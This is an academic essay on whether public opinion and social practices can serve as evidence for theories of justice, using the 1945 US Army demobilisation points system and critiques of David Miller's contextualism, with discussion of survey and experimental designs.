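When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the United States Army had to decide which soldiers to send home and which to keep in service or send to fight Japan. Britain had faced the same problem after the First World War and had first released men who could show they had a job waiting. Soldiers soon forged letters from employers, and resentment among those left behind led to mutinies. Winston Churchill then based the order of release on length of service instead.

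In a first survey, the US Army asked its soldiers about seven factors that might decide who left the Army first: combat, service overseas, total service, dependent children, marriage, skills that industry needed, and age. Soldiers considered the first four most important. A second questionnaire went to 25,000 soldiers. Overseas service got the most votes everywhere, from 45 per cent in Alaska to 56 per cent in the South Pacific. Dependants came next, with 47 per cent in Europe and 38 per cent in the South Pacific. The most common written comment was that combat deserved credit in addition to the credit for overseas service.

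In September 1944 the army magazine *Yank* (1944) described the plan as "Selective Service in reverse". The Army would first decide which soldiers it still needed, then release the others in order of their points. The table shows the point values the Army announced in May 1945 and applies them to two invented soldiers.

| Factor | Points | Rifleman with no children | Supply clerk with three children |
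|---|---|---|---|
| Service since September 1940 | 1 per month | 36 | 36 |
| Service overseas | 1 more per month | 18 | 18 |
| Combat | 5 per decoration or campaign star | 25 | 0 |
| Children under 18 | 12 per child, up to three | 0 | 36 |
| Total | | 79 | 90 |

Both men have served for three years, including 18 months abroad. The rifleman has fought in three campaigns and has a Purple Heart, the medal for wounds, and a Bronze Star. Soldiers needed 85 points to go home, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered*, so the clerk can leave and the rifleman can't. If the clerk had only two children, he would have 78 points, one fewer than the rifleman.

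### The principles behind the points

The points for children most clearly reflect need, though mainly the need of the children, who weren't in the Army, rather than the soldier's own. A soldier got no points for having a wife. The limit of three children is harder to explain, since a fourth child needs a father as much as the first. Perhaps the Army didn't want fathers of large families to move ahead of everyone else.

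The points for service seem to reflect equality more than desert. Although they look like a reward for contribution, a month spent peeling potatoes in Kansas counted as much as a month spent training pilots there. That makes more sense if the Army saw service as a burden to share equally, so that those who had served longest should leave first. The extra point for each month overseas fits this reading, since service abroad was usually a heavier burden.

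The combat points combined several ideas. A Silver Star rewarded bravery, which is a form of desert. A soldier could receive a Purple Heart through bad luck, so its points look more like compensation. A campaign star showed only that he had taken part. The Army gave five points for each, which made the system simple but hid these differences.

The whole formula is

score = months of service + months overseas + 5 × (decorations and campaign stars) + 12 × (children, up to three)

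Because the Army added the factors together, they always traded off at the same rate. A child was worth a year of service at home or six months abroad, however long the soldier had already served. Elster points out that people may not weigh such things this way. In a layoff, for example, we might want ability to count for less when choosing between a worker with one child and a worker with none than when choosing between a worker with ten children and a worker with nine. He suggests multiplying the factors, as in x^a × y^(1−a), where x and y are a person's scores on two factors and a is a number between 0 and 1. A simple product would give every childless person a score of zero, so the formula would need adjusting. The Army's limit on how many children counted was a cruder way to make additional children count for less.

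The formula is more informative than most survey answers because it gives each factor a weight. But the soldiers' votes helped decide only which factors to include, not how much each would count. Soldiers ranked overseas service first, yet one child brought as many points as the extra credit for a full year abroad. Single men later complained that fathers got too many points, while fathers complained that they got too few. The weights are therefore better evidence of what Army planners thought acceptable than of what soldiers thought fair.

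### Why ask the soldiers?

Fred Vinson, the official in charge of returning the economy to peacetime, announced that the standards were "based on the views of the enlisted personnel themselves", as Newsday's *From the archives* records. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, had given a practical reason in a memorandum the year before, writing that the Army would have a morale problem unless it used "the priorities that soldier opinion would approve". The Army's Research Branch, which ran the surveys, existed to give commanders facts about soldiers' attitudes that might help them make policy, according to SSRC's *The American Soldier 40 Years Later*.

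None of this means that the Army thought soldiers' opinions made the system just. But it was also fair to ask them, because they were competing for places on the ships and knew what service was like. Officials couldn't safely rely on their own sense of what soldiers would find fair. Patterson expected soldiers to attach little value to having children, but they ranked it second.

Soldiers also had an interest in the answer. Men in the South Pacific voted for overseas service more often than men in Alaska, perhaps because more of them would benefit or because they knew better how hard it was. Wives and children had a stake too, but the Army didn't survey them. AI developers who consult the public must also decide whether to ask everyone or mainly the people a system affects.

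### What is a rule for?

Miller's main objection to learning about justice from practices is that we can't tell which values guide a practice just by looking at it. He gives the example of tort law, under which people who injure others may have to compensate them. Some scholars think its purpose is corrective justice, which requires people to repair the losses they wrongfully cause. Others think its purpose is to allocate the costs of accidents efficiently.

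Suppose a delivery company doesn't replace a van's worn brakes, and the van hits a cyclist. New brakes would have cost £200. Without them there was a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing £50,000, which is an expected cost of £500. Someone who believes in corrective justice and someone who cares about efficiency would both want the court to order the company to pay, the first because it carelessly injured the cyclist, and the second because companies will then spend £200 to avoid an expected loss of £500.

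Researchers can look for cases where the two purposes lead to different verdicts, but this doesn't fully answer Miller's objection, because they can sort the cases only if they already know roughly what corrective justice is. If they tried to learn what justice means from tort law alone, they would mistake some rules that serve efficiency or social stability for rules of justice. The same difficulty arises with the Army's system. Its first step, keeping the soldiers it still needed, was meant to help win the war, and a researcher has to know this before she can treat the rest of the system as evidence about fairness.

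Neither the wording of a rule nor its results reliably show its purpose. In the 1920s, after a public scandal over Harvard's quotas for Jewish students, Yale adopted rules that didn't mention religion. It sought students from many regions in order to admit fewer applicants from New York, where many Jews lived. In kidney allocation, doctors who choose the patients least likely to reject a kidney give disproportionately few to Black patients, partly because tissue types differ between groups and there are fewer Black donors. Anyone who looked only at the results might wrongly conclude that the doctors intended this disparity.

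A rule may not express the view of anyone who made it. Elster notes that legislators often settle such rules by bargaining and may trade them for something unrelated. One party might accept a quota for a group of immigrants in return for votes on another bill. The quota then shows what the parties were willing to exchange, which may not be what either thinks is just.

### Looking at how rules change

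In his review of *Local Justice*, the economist Alvin Roth (1993) concludes that we may need to study how rules change to work out what they are for. When American hospitals gave transplant patients priority for time on the waiting list, he reports, some doctors began listing unborn babies with heart defects so that the babies would be born with waiting time already built up. The rule presumably rewarded waiting because most patients get sicker as they wait, but many of these babies were in no danger until birth. The authorities then changed the rules.

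The US Navy's first published plan for sending sailors home in 1945 gave points for age, length of service and dependants, but nothing for time at sea. More than 85 per cent of the people who wrote to complain objected to this omission. One congressman asked how the Navy could treat desk clerks like men who had risked their lives. Within a month the Navy added a quarter of a point for each month of service outside the United States. A researcher who had read only the original plan would have concluded that sailors didn't think hardship at sea mattered.

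People who write to complain are not a representative sample, but the reaction fits the Army's surveys, in which soldiers also ranked overseas service first. Miller says that people's complaints are a good guide to what they think is fair. A rule that survives criticism from the people it affects is therefore better evidence of shared views than a newly announced one, but only if those people are free to complain.

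### Can practices be used against the powerful?

Miller shares Busen's worry that dominant classes may have shaped practices in their own interests. If landlords wrote tenancy law, its rules may show only what landlords wanted. Tenants might follow them for generations because they have nowhere else to live.

Honneth offers the most developed reply. He criticises Miller's account of fit, but he too builds a theory of justice from existing institutions, in *Freedom's Right* (2014). His method, which he calls "normative reconstruction", is to ask what values people rely on when they accept an institution as legitimate, and then examine how far its present rules realise those values. The result can be a demand for large reforms.

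Honneth applies this to the labour market. He argues that people accept markets as legitimate only insofar as they can see them as a form of cooperation that serves everyone's interests. If employers can pay wages that nobody can live on, the market fails by this standard, even if the law allows them and the workers have signed contracts. A critic can therefore object to such wages by appealing to a standard that people already hold.

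It is hard to decide which values an institution really depends on. An employer might reply that markets depend only on people's freedom to make whatever agreements they like, and that the low wages are consistent with that freedom. Honneth can cite the history of unions and labour law as evidence that people have expected more, but the employer can cite the history of free contract. The same problem arises with tort law, and someone reconstructing an institution's values can settle it only by judging some parts of the institution's history to be more important than others.

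Haslanger (2023) suggests looking at different practices. She argues that social values develop within practices and that people can rebuild them there, which is one reason to help oppressed people solve their own problems. In the tenancy example, a researcher might learn more from how a tenants' union divides repairs and legal help among its members than from the leases. Haslanger thinks values that develop this way can still be objective, but that theory alone can't discover them. Her approach reduces the influence of the powerful on the evidence, though the researcher still has to decide whose practices to study.

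### Fieldwork and behaviour

Lisa Herzog and Bernardo Zacka argue that political theorists should learn from ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods with the people they study. For *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), Zacka worked for eight months as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in an American city. He describes how staff with too little time and too many clients can become indifferent, or come to see themselves mainly as rule enforcers or mainly as carers.

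This kind of work can reveal questions of justice that a rulebook or a survey would not. Suppose a man who can't read arrives with a ten-page form while twenty people wait behind him. The rules entitle all clients to help but don't specify how long the receptionist should spend with him. If she helps him with every page, she puts his need ahead of giving everyone an equal share of her time. An observer can see her do this and ask why. The main weakness is that one agency may be unusual, and another observer might have noticed different things.

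In *Is Political Philosophy Impossible?* (2017), Jonathan Floyd argues that people's thoughts about politics are too inconsistent to support any set of principles, even after careful reflection. He therefore proposes "normative behaviourism", which judges principles by how people act when they live under institutions based on them. He looks especially at crime and insurrection, which he treats as signs of serious dissatisfaction. He thinks this evidence favours liberal democracy with fairly high economic equality.

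People who risk prison to oppose a government are probably expressing a more serious view than people who answer a survey. But fear can keep people quiet, so low unrest may reflect good policing or a brutal secret police. Even if a principle does produce peaceful behaviour, we need a reason to think this makes the principle just rather than merely stable. Miller made a similar point about tort law when he listed social stability as a separate purpose.

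The demobilisation also shows how hard it can be to interpret unrest. Concordia Memory Project's *World War II Demobilization* describes a march by 4,000 soldiers in Manila on Christmas Day 1945, after a ship home was cancelled. The soldiers were dissatisfied with how slowly the Army was sending people home. They could have protested even if they thought the points system put them in the right order, and one would have to ask them to find out whether they did.

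### When rules and answers disagree

The Army continued to survey soldiers, and a July 1945 survey listed by Zooniverse covered both the points system and officers' reasons for keeping men who had reached 85 points. These are separate issues because a soldier can approve of a rule and resent how his commander applies it. Besides observing what happened to him, researchers can use a survey to find out whether he thinks the rule or its application is unfair.

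When a rule and a survey disagree, knowing why helps to decide which is better evidence of people's views. The members of the housing co-operative gave a vague answer to a vague question, so their rule is the better evidence. In the Navy's case the survey was the better evidence, because officials had written the rule and the sailors had not yet had a chance to object. The co-operative members' long obedience to their rule would count for much less if they saw how the flats were allocated and still said that everyone should have an equal chance of a large one. They might have put up with the rule only to avoid a quarrel with their neighbours.

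Agreement between survey answers and existing rules can also be misleading, since people may base their views on those rules, as they may on existing pay differences. Suppose one hospital allocates a scarce treatment by waiting time and another by lottery, and patients at each say that their own hospital's method is fair. The survey matches the rule at both hospitals, but the patients may just have got used to it. Researchers could learn more by describing both methods to people who have used neither, or by checking whether patients who move from one hospital to the other change their minds.

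## Whether the data show that people are contextualists

Surveys, experiments and the rules of organisations all suggest that desert counts for more in some settings, and need or equality in others. But Miller's claim that people are practising contextualists is about individuals, and most of the evidence so far consists of averages and majorities.

### Disagreement about principles or about contexts

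Ulas points out that in every study Miller cites, some respondents take the opposite view from the majority. Miller predicts that most people will favour desert at work and most will favour need in the family. But the same majorities could appear if many people applied a single principle to all cases, some of them desert and others need, and only the rest changed principle with the context. Ulas concludes that the data are also consistent with people disagreeing about justice at the most basic level.

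Miller could say that by "what the people think" he means what most of them think, and Ulas sees a hint of this where Miller mentions people with "deviant views". This reading would make his theory easier to confirm. But if public opinion helps make a principle right, it is unclear why the majority's opinion should settle what is just for someone who disagrees.

Miller's main reply is that people can agree on his framework and still disagree about a case. For example, they may disagree about hiring a relative only because they differ on whether the family or the firm comes first. Buckley quotes Miller as expecting that clashes of principle will mostly disappear once the context is properly specified.

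In his reply to Baderin and colleagues, Miller adds two more kinds of disagreement that he thinks leave his theory intact. Social position can bias people, for instance when they need to justify their own pay to themselves. People may also respond to something other than justice. If researchers ask how to award prizes in a school class, some respondents will object to prizes because they make children competitive. Their answers will look odd, even if they agree with everyone else about which child deserves the prize.

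Some disagreement surely arises in these ways. But Miller can give the same explanations for any result unless researchers find out separately how people classify a case. Suppose 100 people judge an employee who helps her brother get a job at her firm, and 50 approve. The researchers also ask whether the family tie or the tie to the firm matters more here, and people split evenly. If 45 of the 50 who put the family first approve, but only 5 of the 50 who put the firm first, the ranking of contexts explains most of the disagreement. If 25 in each group approve, it explains none.

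Even the first result could mislead, because someone who approves of the favour may say that family matters more to justify her verdict. It would be safer to specify the context in advance. Some respondents could read that the company is a small business the family runs to support its members, and others that it is a large company whose shareholders expect managers to hire on merit. Miller should expect people to agree more within each version than they did about the vague case. If each group is still evenly split, people probably disagree about the principle.

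The evidence described earlier is not encouraging for Miller. The students in Cappelen's experiment all had the same simple relationship to each other, but they seemed to hold different ideals of fairness. However, neither the experiment nor the surveys asked people how they saw the relationship, so Miller's reply remains largely untested. Ulas adds that little of Miller's evidence comes from in-depth interviews, which could reveal why people answer as they do.

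Ulas also worries that Miller developed his theory before he examined the surveys. Ten years before *Principles of Social Justice*, Miller published *Market, State and Community*, whose title already lists the theory's three contexts. He was strongly committed to the framework by the time he turned to the surveys, and may have read them too favourably. Miller could answer that he first arrived at the theory by living in a society and noticing how people talk about fairness, but as Ulas says, formal studies would then play a smaller part in his method than he claims. Scientists usually start with a hypothesis too, so the order matters only because Miller has so many ways to explain away an unexpected answer.

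### What totals can't tell us

An invented example shows how little we can learn from majorities. Suppose that 100 people each judge one case at work and one in a family, choosing between desert and need in each. 60 choose desert at work, but only 30 do in the family. The table gives three ways this could happen.

| | Fewest changes | Unrelated answers | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert in both cases | 30 | 18 | 0 |
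| Desert at work, need in the family | 30 | 42 | 60 |
| Need at work, desert in the family | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Need in both cases | 40 | 28 | 10 |
| **People who changed principle** | **30** | **54** | **90** |

Every column has 60 people choosing desert at work and 30 choosing it in the family. If *a* people choose desert in both cases, then 60 − *a* choose it only at work and 30 − *a* choose it only in the family, so the number who change is

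(60 − *a*) + (30 − *a*) = 90 − 2*a*

Since *a* can be anything from 0 to 30, between 30 and 90 people changed principle. The middle column shows the case where a person's answer about work doesn't help predict her answer about the family.

In the left-hand column, 70 of the 100 people apply the same principle in both cases, though they disagree about which one. Ulas's alternative would then be true of most of the public, even though the majority view changed between the cases as Miller predicted. In the right-hand column, nearly everyone changes principle, but 30 people do the opposite of what Miller predicts, rewarding desert at home and relieving need at work. The number who behave as contextualists in Miller's sense therefore lies between 30 and 60.

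Totals that stay the same are just as hard to interpret. If 50 people choose desert in each case, nobody may have changed principle, or everybody may have. We would know only that as many people switched to desert as switched away from it, which would still count against Miller.

### Asking the same person more than once

A within-subject design removes this uncertainty because each person answers both questions, so researchers can count the people in each row of the table. Gilgen's data seem to allow this count, but her comparison of averages gives only a lower limit.

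The count will include some mistakes. Suppose everyone always follows one principle, but each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being a slip. About 18 people in 100 will then slip on just one of the two questions and appear to have changed principle. About nine of them will seem to have moved in Miller's direction and nine in the opposite direction. So if many people move in the opposite direction, some of those who moved in Miller's direction may also have made slips. Researchers can check for this by repeating a question later and counting how many people change their answer.

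Researchers can also use more cases. With one work case and one family case, someone who answers by tossing a coin has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing desert at work and need in the family. With three of each, her chance of choosing desert in every work case and need in every family case is only 1 in 64. Using several cases also tests whether people are consistent within a context, which contextualism requires as much as it requires change between contexts.

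People who see both kinds of case may guess what the researcher is looking for, and may exaggerate the difference or hide it to seem consistent. Researchers can vary the order, leave a week between the questions, or compare the first answers of people who started with different cases. But comparing cases can also help people notice what they care about. Bauer and Romann's respondents, for example, distinguished clearly between kinds of need only after seeing all four. Miller wants considered judgements, so for him the answers people give with both cases in view may be the better evidence.

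### One principle applied to different facts

Even if every respondent changed from desert to need in the way Miller predicts, they might not be contextualists. Contextualism, as Miller defines it, rules out any master principle of justice, and people who judge families and firms differently could be applying one such principle to different facts. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes rest for one patient and exercise for another may be following the single principle of doing whatever will make the patient well.

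Psychologists and economists have proposed several principles that might unify people's judgments about justice. In *Equity, equality, and need*, Wagstaff (1994) combines need, equality and reward for contribution with people's causal responsibility for what happens, in a single principle he calls "equity as desert", and reports two studies in support. He rejects the common view in psychology that need, equality and reward for contribution each apply in their own sphere. A principle of this kind might imply that a salesman who brings in more business deserves a larger bonus because he is responsible for the extra sales, that a child who is deaf through no fault of her own deserves help, and that people who are equally responsible for a result deserve equal shares.

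The economist James Konow made a similar proposal in *A positive theory of economic fairness* (1996). Under his "Accountability Principle", people's shares should vary with things they can influence, such as how hard they work, but not with things they can't, such as a physical handicap. He presents the principle as part of a theory of the values that people share across contexts.

This principle deals easily with the bonus, but the hearing aid is more difficult. If the parents are dividing money, a rule that ignores the child's deafness gives her the same amount as her brother. She gets the hearing aid only if the parents are supposed to equalise how well their children can hear or live. Someone who measures shares in money at work and in well-being at home is again relying on context, and needs to explain why the measure changes.

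Konow (2001) later defended a more flexible view in *Fair and Square*, that justice is "context-dependent" but not "context-specific". He thinks there are three general principles, which people interpret differently depending on the situation, and he supports this with telephone interviews and written questionnaires. On this view, a principle still applies at work, though it may require something different there.

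A third possibility is that people favour whatever division best serves the relationship. They would reward performance in firms because doing so keeps firms productive, and meet need in families because doing so keeps families together. Miller comes close to this view when he says, in a passage Buckley quotes, that a group's principle of distribution not only reflects its relationships but also "helps to constitute those relations for the future". But Miller thinks desert is a reason in its own right to pay the better salesman more, even if doing so affects nobody's future behaviour.

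### How evidence could separate them

To test a master principle, researchers need cases where it and contextualism lead to different answers. If the principle is based on responsibility, they could describe two people in equal need, only one of whom caused their own need, and vary whether the people sharing the resources are friends or strangers. Responsibility should matter among friends too if it lies behind all judgements of fairness, but much less if solidaristic groups simply go by need.

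Some existing evidence favours Miller on this point. In *Needs-Based Justice*, Miller reports that people generally give less to those who caused their own need, but cites a 1980 study by Lamm and Schwinger in which people were willing to overlook this between friends. The result would be more convincing if we knew that the participants were thinking about justice and not about how generous friends should be. Scarcity also seems to matter. Miller cites research by Linda Skitka and Philip Tetlock suggesting that when resources are plentiful, only political conservatives want to withhold them from people responsible for their own need. This doesn't fit a simple principle of responsibility, but it doesn't fit the principle-to-context framework very well either, because the relationship between the people involved has not changed.

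Testing whether people favour whatever serves the relationship requires a different case. Suppose two business partners are closing their company and moving to different countries. They have £10,000 left to divide, and one of them did most of the work. No future cooperation depends on how they divide it. If people still say that the harder-working partner should get more, they probably regard desert as a reason in itself.

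Researchers could also describe a firm where merit bonuses would cause so much resentment that sales would fall, and ask separately what would be fair and what the manager should do. Someone who answers that merit bonuses would be fair, but that the manager should pay everyone the same to avoid trouble, distinguishes justice from what is good for the firm. If most people instead decided, after learning about the resentment, that equal bonuses were the fair ones, this would count against Miller.

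To distinguish Konow's general principles from Miller's framework, the case should include severe need where Miller expects desert to govern. For example, one of three employees sharing a bonus pool might be about to lose her home. If respondents say it would be fair to give her more of the pool, need seems to apply at work too. Miller could reply that colleagues are also members of a community, but he would have to say beforehand when this second relationship counts.

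These tests can exclude particular master principles, but someone can always propose another, so data alone can't establish Miller's claim that no master principle exists. The claim can become more plausible as specific candidates fail. But no experiment can exclude a principle such as "give people whatever suits their relationship", because it only restates contextualism and so agrees with it in every case.

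### Reasons that people find afterwards

These tests assume that people's judgements depend on principles in some orderly way, which Baderin doubts. On her reading, Miller thinks that people start from general principles, add their beliefs about the facts, and arrive at a verdict. A philosopher can then correct a verdict by pointing out a mistake about the facts or a conflict with the person's own principles. Baderin argues that people often do the reverse, more like barristers, who look for arguments to support the conclusion they want, than like judges, who apply the law to the evidence.

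She cites studies in which people appealed to consequences or to absolute duties, depending on which supported the verdict they preferred. In one line of research, people said incest was wrong because it did harm, but still condemned it when researchers described a case in which no harm could result. Verdicts can also affect what people believe about the facts. In another study, participants read about a man who left a restaurant without paying, either because he had heard his daughter had been in an accident or because he wanted to steal. A week later, those who had read about the thief remembered the bill as significantly larger.

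Baderin's political example is inheritance tax. Most people in Britain and the United States strongly support equal opportunity, but inheritance tax is widely unpopular. On Miller's approach, a philosopher might defend the tax by appealing to people's belief in equal opportunity. Baderin thinks research in Britain shows why this may not work.

In this research, reported in *Inheritance tax*, Lewis and White (2006) held workshops with a small group chosen to be broadly representative of the population. Facilitators and invited experts gave the participants information and arguments, and the researchers looked at whether their opinions changed. One of the researchers' questions was whether people would accept the tax more readily if it paid for capital grants to young citizens. In an earlier poll, 51 per cent had agreed that "no inheritances should be taxed".

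Participants often began by saying that the tax takes money from people who have worked hard for it all their lives. The facilitators pointed out that the heirs have not earned it. According to Baderin, the participants then looked for another reason instead of reconsidering, for example that the family, rather than the individual, had earned the money. She takes this as a sign that their opposition to the tax was more basic than any principle they gave for it.

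This is a plausible reading, but people can have more than one reason to begin with. Someone who turns down a job because of the salary may still refuse a higher offer because she disliked the commute all along. To show that the participants were rationalising, researchers would have to remove all their reasons and find that the verdict stayed the same. The incest study comes closer to doing this, though participants may not have believed that the case was harmless.

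Opposition to the tax is also less fixed than the example suggests. *Can public opposition to inheritance tax be weakened?* (Prabhakar, 2009) found deep-rooted opposition in focus groups, but also found that presenting the tax differently could soften it. The New Statesman (2023) reports that about half of voters usually call the tax unfair, but that about 75 per cent of people supported it in research by the think tank Demos when the question specified a threshold. Most supported the existing threshold of £325,000. Goss's (2023) slides on the Demos research add that some people think the tax is unfair because of its design, and may prefer reform to abolition.

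If people opposed the tax because they thought it fell on ordinary estates, and changed their minds when they learned about the threshold, they behaved as Miller expects people to when a factual mistake is corrected. But the new question may also have influenced their answers, since asking about a threshold makes the tax sound moderate. Goss warns that people asked about fairness think about the morality of the tax, while many people considering an actual reform care more about what it will cost them. We therefore can't tell from the polls whether principles or verdicts come first, though the results show that a verdict on "inheritance tax" may be too vague to count as a firm starting point.

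Baderin's objection is most serious for Miller's evidence from studies that ask people to state their principles. A manager who wants to help a friend on her team might cite his hard work when he has performed well and his three children when he has not. A researcher who recorded only her reasons would see desert in one case and need in the other, and might mistake favouritism for sensitivity to context. The objection matters less for vignette studies, where researchers look at people's verdicts and not their reasons, because verdicts can vary with context even if people never consult a principle first. But Miller also wants to use people's principles to correct their verdicts, which requires him to show that the principles deserve more weight.

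### Does a rational reconstruction report what people think?

In his reply to Baderin and colleagues, Miller accepts much of what Baderin says about psychology, including that general principles don't control people's concrete beliefs. But he offers a "rational reconstruction", an account of what people would believe if they thought their position through with proper attention to logic and consistency. He says he is not trying to describe existing beliefs as accurately as possible, including those that people refuse to give up.

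Miller illustrates this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and the slower thinking that takes over when a problem gets difficult. Someone whose answer changes depending on whether the options are described as "lives saved" or "lives lost" can see on reflection that something has gone wrong. Miller claims only that people will have a reason to accept his reconstruction if they want to be rational and it makes sense of much of what they already believe. He doesn't predict that everyone will accept it.

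Whether this still counts as reporting what people think depends on how much he has to change. If someone favours equal pay for equal work but forgets to apply this to part-time staff, a corrected answer reports her view more accurately than her original one did, and she would probably welcome the correction.

Inheritance tax is a harder case. Logic shows that people's belief in equal opportunity conflicts with their belief in parents' freedom to leave money to their children, but not which belief should take priority. If Miller says that people should accept the tax because equal opportunity is their deeper belief, he needs evidence that it is deeper for them, or an argument that it ought to be. Baderin thinks Miller lacks the evidence. The argument would be Miller's own, and would again raise Enoch's question of why corrected opinions should have more authority than actual ones.

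Ulas describes a similar problem even for people who accept the whole framework. He compares Miller's approach with Bernard Williams's view that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from motives she already has. Williams admitted that such deliberation can be more or less ambitious, so people could start from the same place and reach opposite conclusions. Miller and Walzer have both defended a kind of market socialism, but someone who agrees that firms should distribute rewards by desert and that citizens should be equal might think it enough to cap the ratio between the highest and lowest incomes. Miller concedes that a conceptual account of justice doesn't lead directly to a proposal such as market socialism.

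A reconstruction is therefore partly a report and partly a recommendation. Workshops can help to separate the two, because researchers can show people the conflict between their beliefs and see which one they revise. If most of them resolve it as the philosopher did, he has some grounds for calling the result their view. If they resolve it differently after careful thought, he can still argue that they should agree with him, but he can't count their answers as evidence for his theory. He should also decide in advance what counts as a failure of reasoning, so that he can't dismiss every unwelcome answer as one that people would give up if they thought more clearly.

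### The studies behind Miller's account of need

The philosopher Thomas Pölzler reviewed the 18 studies that Miller cites in *Needs-Based Justice* on popular judgements about need, to see how well they support one part of Miller's theory. He accepts Miller's reasons for consulting the public and praises his caution, but finds the studies weaker than they look.

Eleven of the 18 studies used only students, and another three used mostly students. This is a particular problem for Miller, because he wants the public to correct the biases of liberal, highly educated philosophers, and students are also more liberal and more educated than average. Studies of students can still show that people apply different principles in different situations, but they are less useful for showing that the public shares a philosopher's intuitions.

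Most of the studies also didn't ask about justice. Only five asked which distribution was most just, while five asked how one should distribute the goods, five asked which distribution people preferred, and two asked what they would do. Someone who says what she would do may be predicting her own behaviour without thinking about what is right. The wording can affect the results, as it did when Lamm and Schwinger told some of their participants to divide resources justly.

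The needs in the studies were nearly all basic. Eleven concerned health, four food and four education, while few or none concerned housing, clothing or physical safety. Miller defines need more broadly, as whatever people must have to avoid harm, and he counts being unable to live a minimally decent life in one's own society as harm. In a rich country, needs might therefore include the chance to marry and have a family, or clothes that one can wear without shame. People may not give such needs the same weight as food or medicine. One of the studies, by Matania and Yaniv, offers some evidence for this. Participants tended to divide grants for learning English equally among students, but gave priority for theatre grants to the most advanced students, who would improve the most.

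There is only one study for Miller's claim that people consider how needy someone is, how needy she is compared with others, and how much it would take to help her. He uses this claim to argue that no single formula can capture what justice according to need requires. But Hurley and colleagues asked people which person had the greatest need, not who should receive the resources. Someone can think that one patient has the greatest need and still give the medicine to another whom it would help more. Pölzler adds that the study didn't test how people compare one person's need with another's.

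His last complaint is that Miller sometimes moves straight from what people believe to what is just. For example, some philosophers doubt that justice should treat needs differently from preferences. Miller answers mainly by citing evidence that ordinary people do treat them differently, including the fruit study by Yaari and Bar-Hillel. But Miller's own method, reflective equilibrium, requires him to test this belief further before he accepts it. Showing that people accept a principle proves that it could guide their actions, but they might also come to accept the opposite principle. They may now think that those who cause their own need have a weaker claim, then change their minds after learning how little control some of those in need had.

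The complaint is fair about this passage but not about the whole chapter. Miller also discusses evidence that people's ratings of justice jump when someone's needs are finally met in full. In the study, a household needed 1,000 units of living space. Miller asks why going from 800 to 1,000 should matter more than going from 600 to 800, since extra space would normally seem more valuable to people who are more cramped. He says he remains puzzled about how to justify the public's view, so here he doesn't treat its popularity as enough to justify it.

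Pölzler's audit weakens the evidence about need in close relationships. It doesn't show that contextualism is false, because it covers need but not desert or equality. Miller cites three works, from 1980, 1985 and 1999, for the claim that friendship makes people more likely to distribute by need. He recognises that the participants may have been putting generosity before justice.

### What different designs can rule out

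Researchers can't answer all these objections with a single study, but they can combine designs. The table applies to studies that are large enough and whose participants read carefully.

| Design | What it can rule out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Different people judge each situation | The situation makes no difference to anyone | Most people apply one principle everywhere, and only a minority change |
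| The same people judge several situations, with some questions repeated | Only a few people change, or the changes are mostly slips | People respond to the type of good or where it came from, not to the relationship |
| The same people judge cases that differ only in the relationship | The type of good or its source explains the change | People apply one master principle, or are more generous to those close to them |
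| Half the participants receive an instruction to divide justly | The instruction makes no difference to how people divide | People understand "justly" in different ways |
| The description makes clear which relationship is at stake | Uncertainty about the context explains all the disagreement | People still disagree about which principle is right, or reject the description |
| A proposed master principle and contextualism predict different verdicts | That particular master principle explains people's judgements | Another master principle explains them |
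| Researchers challenge people's reasons in a workshop | The first reason they gave was the only basis for their verdict | They had other reasons all along, or found new ones to defend the verdict |

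## How far moral views are shared across countries and groups

Even a well-designed study of people in Bern or Hamburg shows only what people there think. Miller's contextualism, however, holds that desert is the right principle for instrumental associations wherever they exist. Public opinion in one country is not enough to support that claim unless publics elsewhere agree.

In *Principles of Social Justice*, Miller gives tentative reasons to think that people in different countries share views about justice. He cites studies that found similar judgements about fairness in the United States, Australia, South Korea, the Philippines and communist Poland. Several of these studies repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment, in which groups choose a rule for distributing income. But people who agree about one question may disagree about others.

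### Three things people could share

People in two countries might accept the same principles, such as that need, desert and equality are each sometimes a good reason for dividing things one way rather than another. They might also apply those principles in the same contexts, rewarding performance in a firm and putting need first in a family. And they might give each principle the same weight when several apply, though they could agree on the principles and contexts and still differ on the weights. Suppose a firm has £10,000 for bonuses and one employee is about to lose her home. People in both countries might give most of the money to the best performers, but those in one might set aside £500 for her and those in the other £3,000.

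A difference in weight is easy to confuse with a difference in pairing. If researchers ask only about the firm, the larger gift could mean that people in the second country care more about need in general, or that they see workmates as a community. To find out which, they would have to ask about other relationships too. The countries differ in weight if need counts for more in every relationship, and in pairing if it counts for more only at work.

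Miller's theory depends mainly on how he pairs principles of justice with types of relationship. Universalists who accept several principles can agree with his list, and he gives no formula for weighing the principles against each other.

### What Europeans put first

The European Values Survey asked people how important various goals are for a just society, including meeting everyone's basic needs (such as food, housing and health care), recognising people's merits, and eliminating big inequalities. Forsé and Parodi analysed the answers in 2009 and found that 84 per cent of respondents in Malta put basic needs first, compared with 57.4 per cent in the Czech Republic.

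Most people in both countries put need before merit, which is good evidence that people in both care about need. The 27-point gap suggests that the two countries give need different weight, but it doesn't measure how different, because someone who thinks need matters slightly more than merit counts the same as someone who would give up almost any reward for merit to feed one more person. People may also prioritize whatever they think their country lacks.

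The survey questions were about society as a whole, so the answers don't show which principles people pair with which settings. A Maltese manager could put basic needs first in the survey and still ignore them when awarding bonuses.

### Refusing an unfair offer

Many comparisons between countries use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers found that proposers offered about 40 per cent of the money on average, and responders refused about 16 per cent of offers (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004). Dutch players refused fewer than 10 per cent of offers, while French and Spanish players refused almost a third.

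These figures don't directly measure what people think is just. Suppose a proposer has €10 to divide and cares only about money. She expects the other player always to accept €4 but to refuse €2 half the time. If she offers €4, she keeps €6. If she offers €2, she keeps €8 half the time and nothing otherwise, or €4 on average. She will therefore offer €4, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that she cares about fairness.

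Refusals are ambiguous too. A player may refuse an offer of €2 because she thinks it is unjust, or because she feels insulted and wants the proposer to lose out. The refusal rate also depends on the offers. If players in two countries refuse everything below €3, the refusal rate will be higher in the country where more of the offers are below €3.

The players are usually strangers who have done nothing to earn the money, so the game hardly involves need or desert. The results show that people in different countries bargain differently, and perhaps that they differ in how much they will give up to resist an unequal division.

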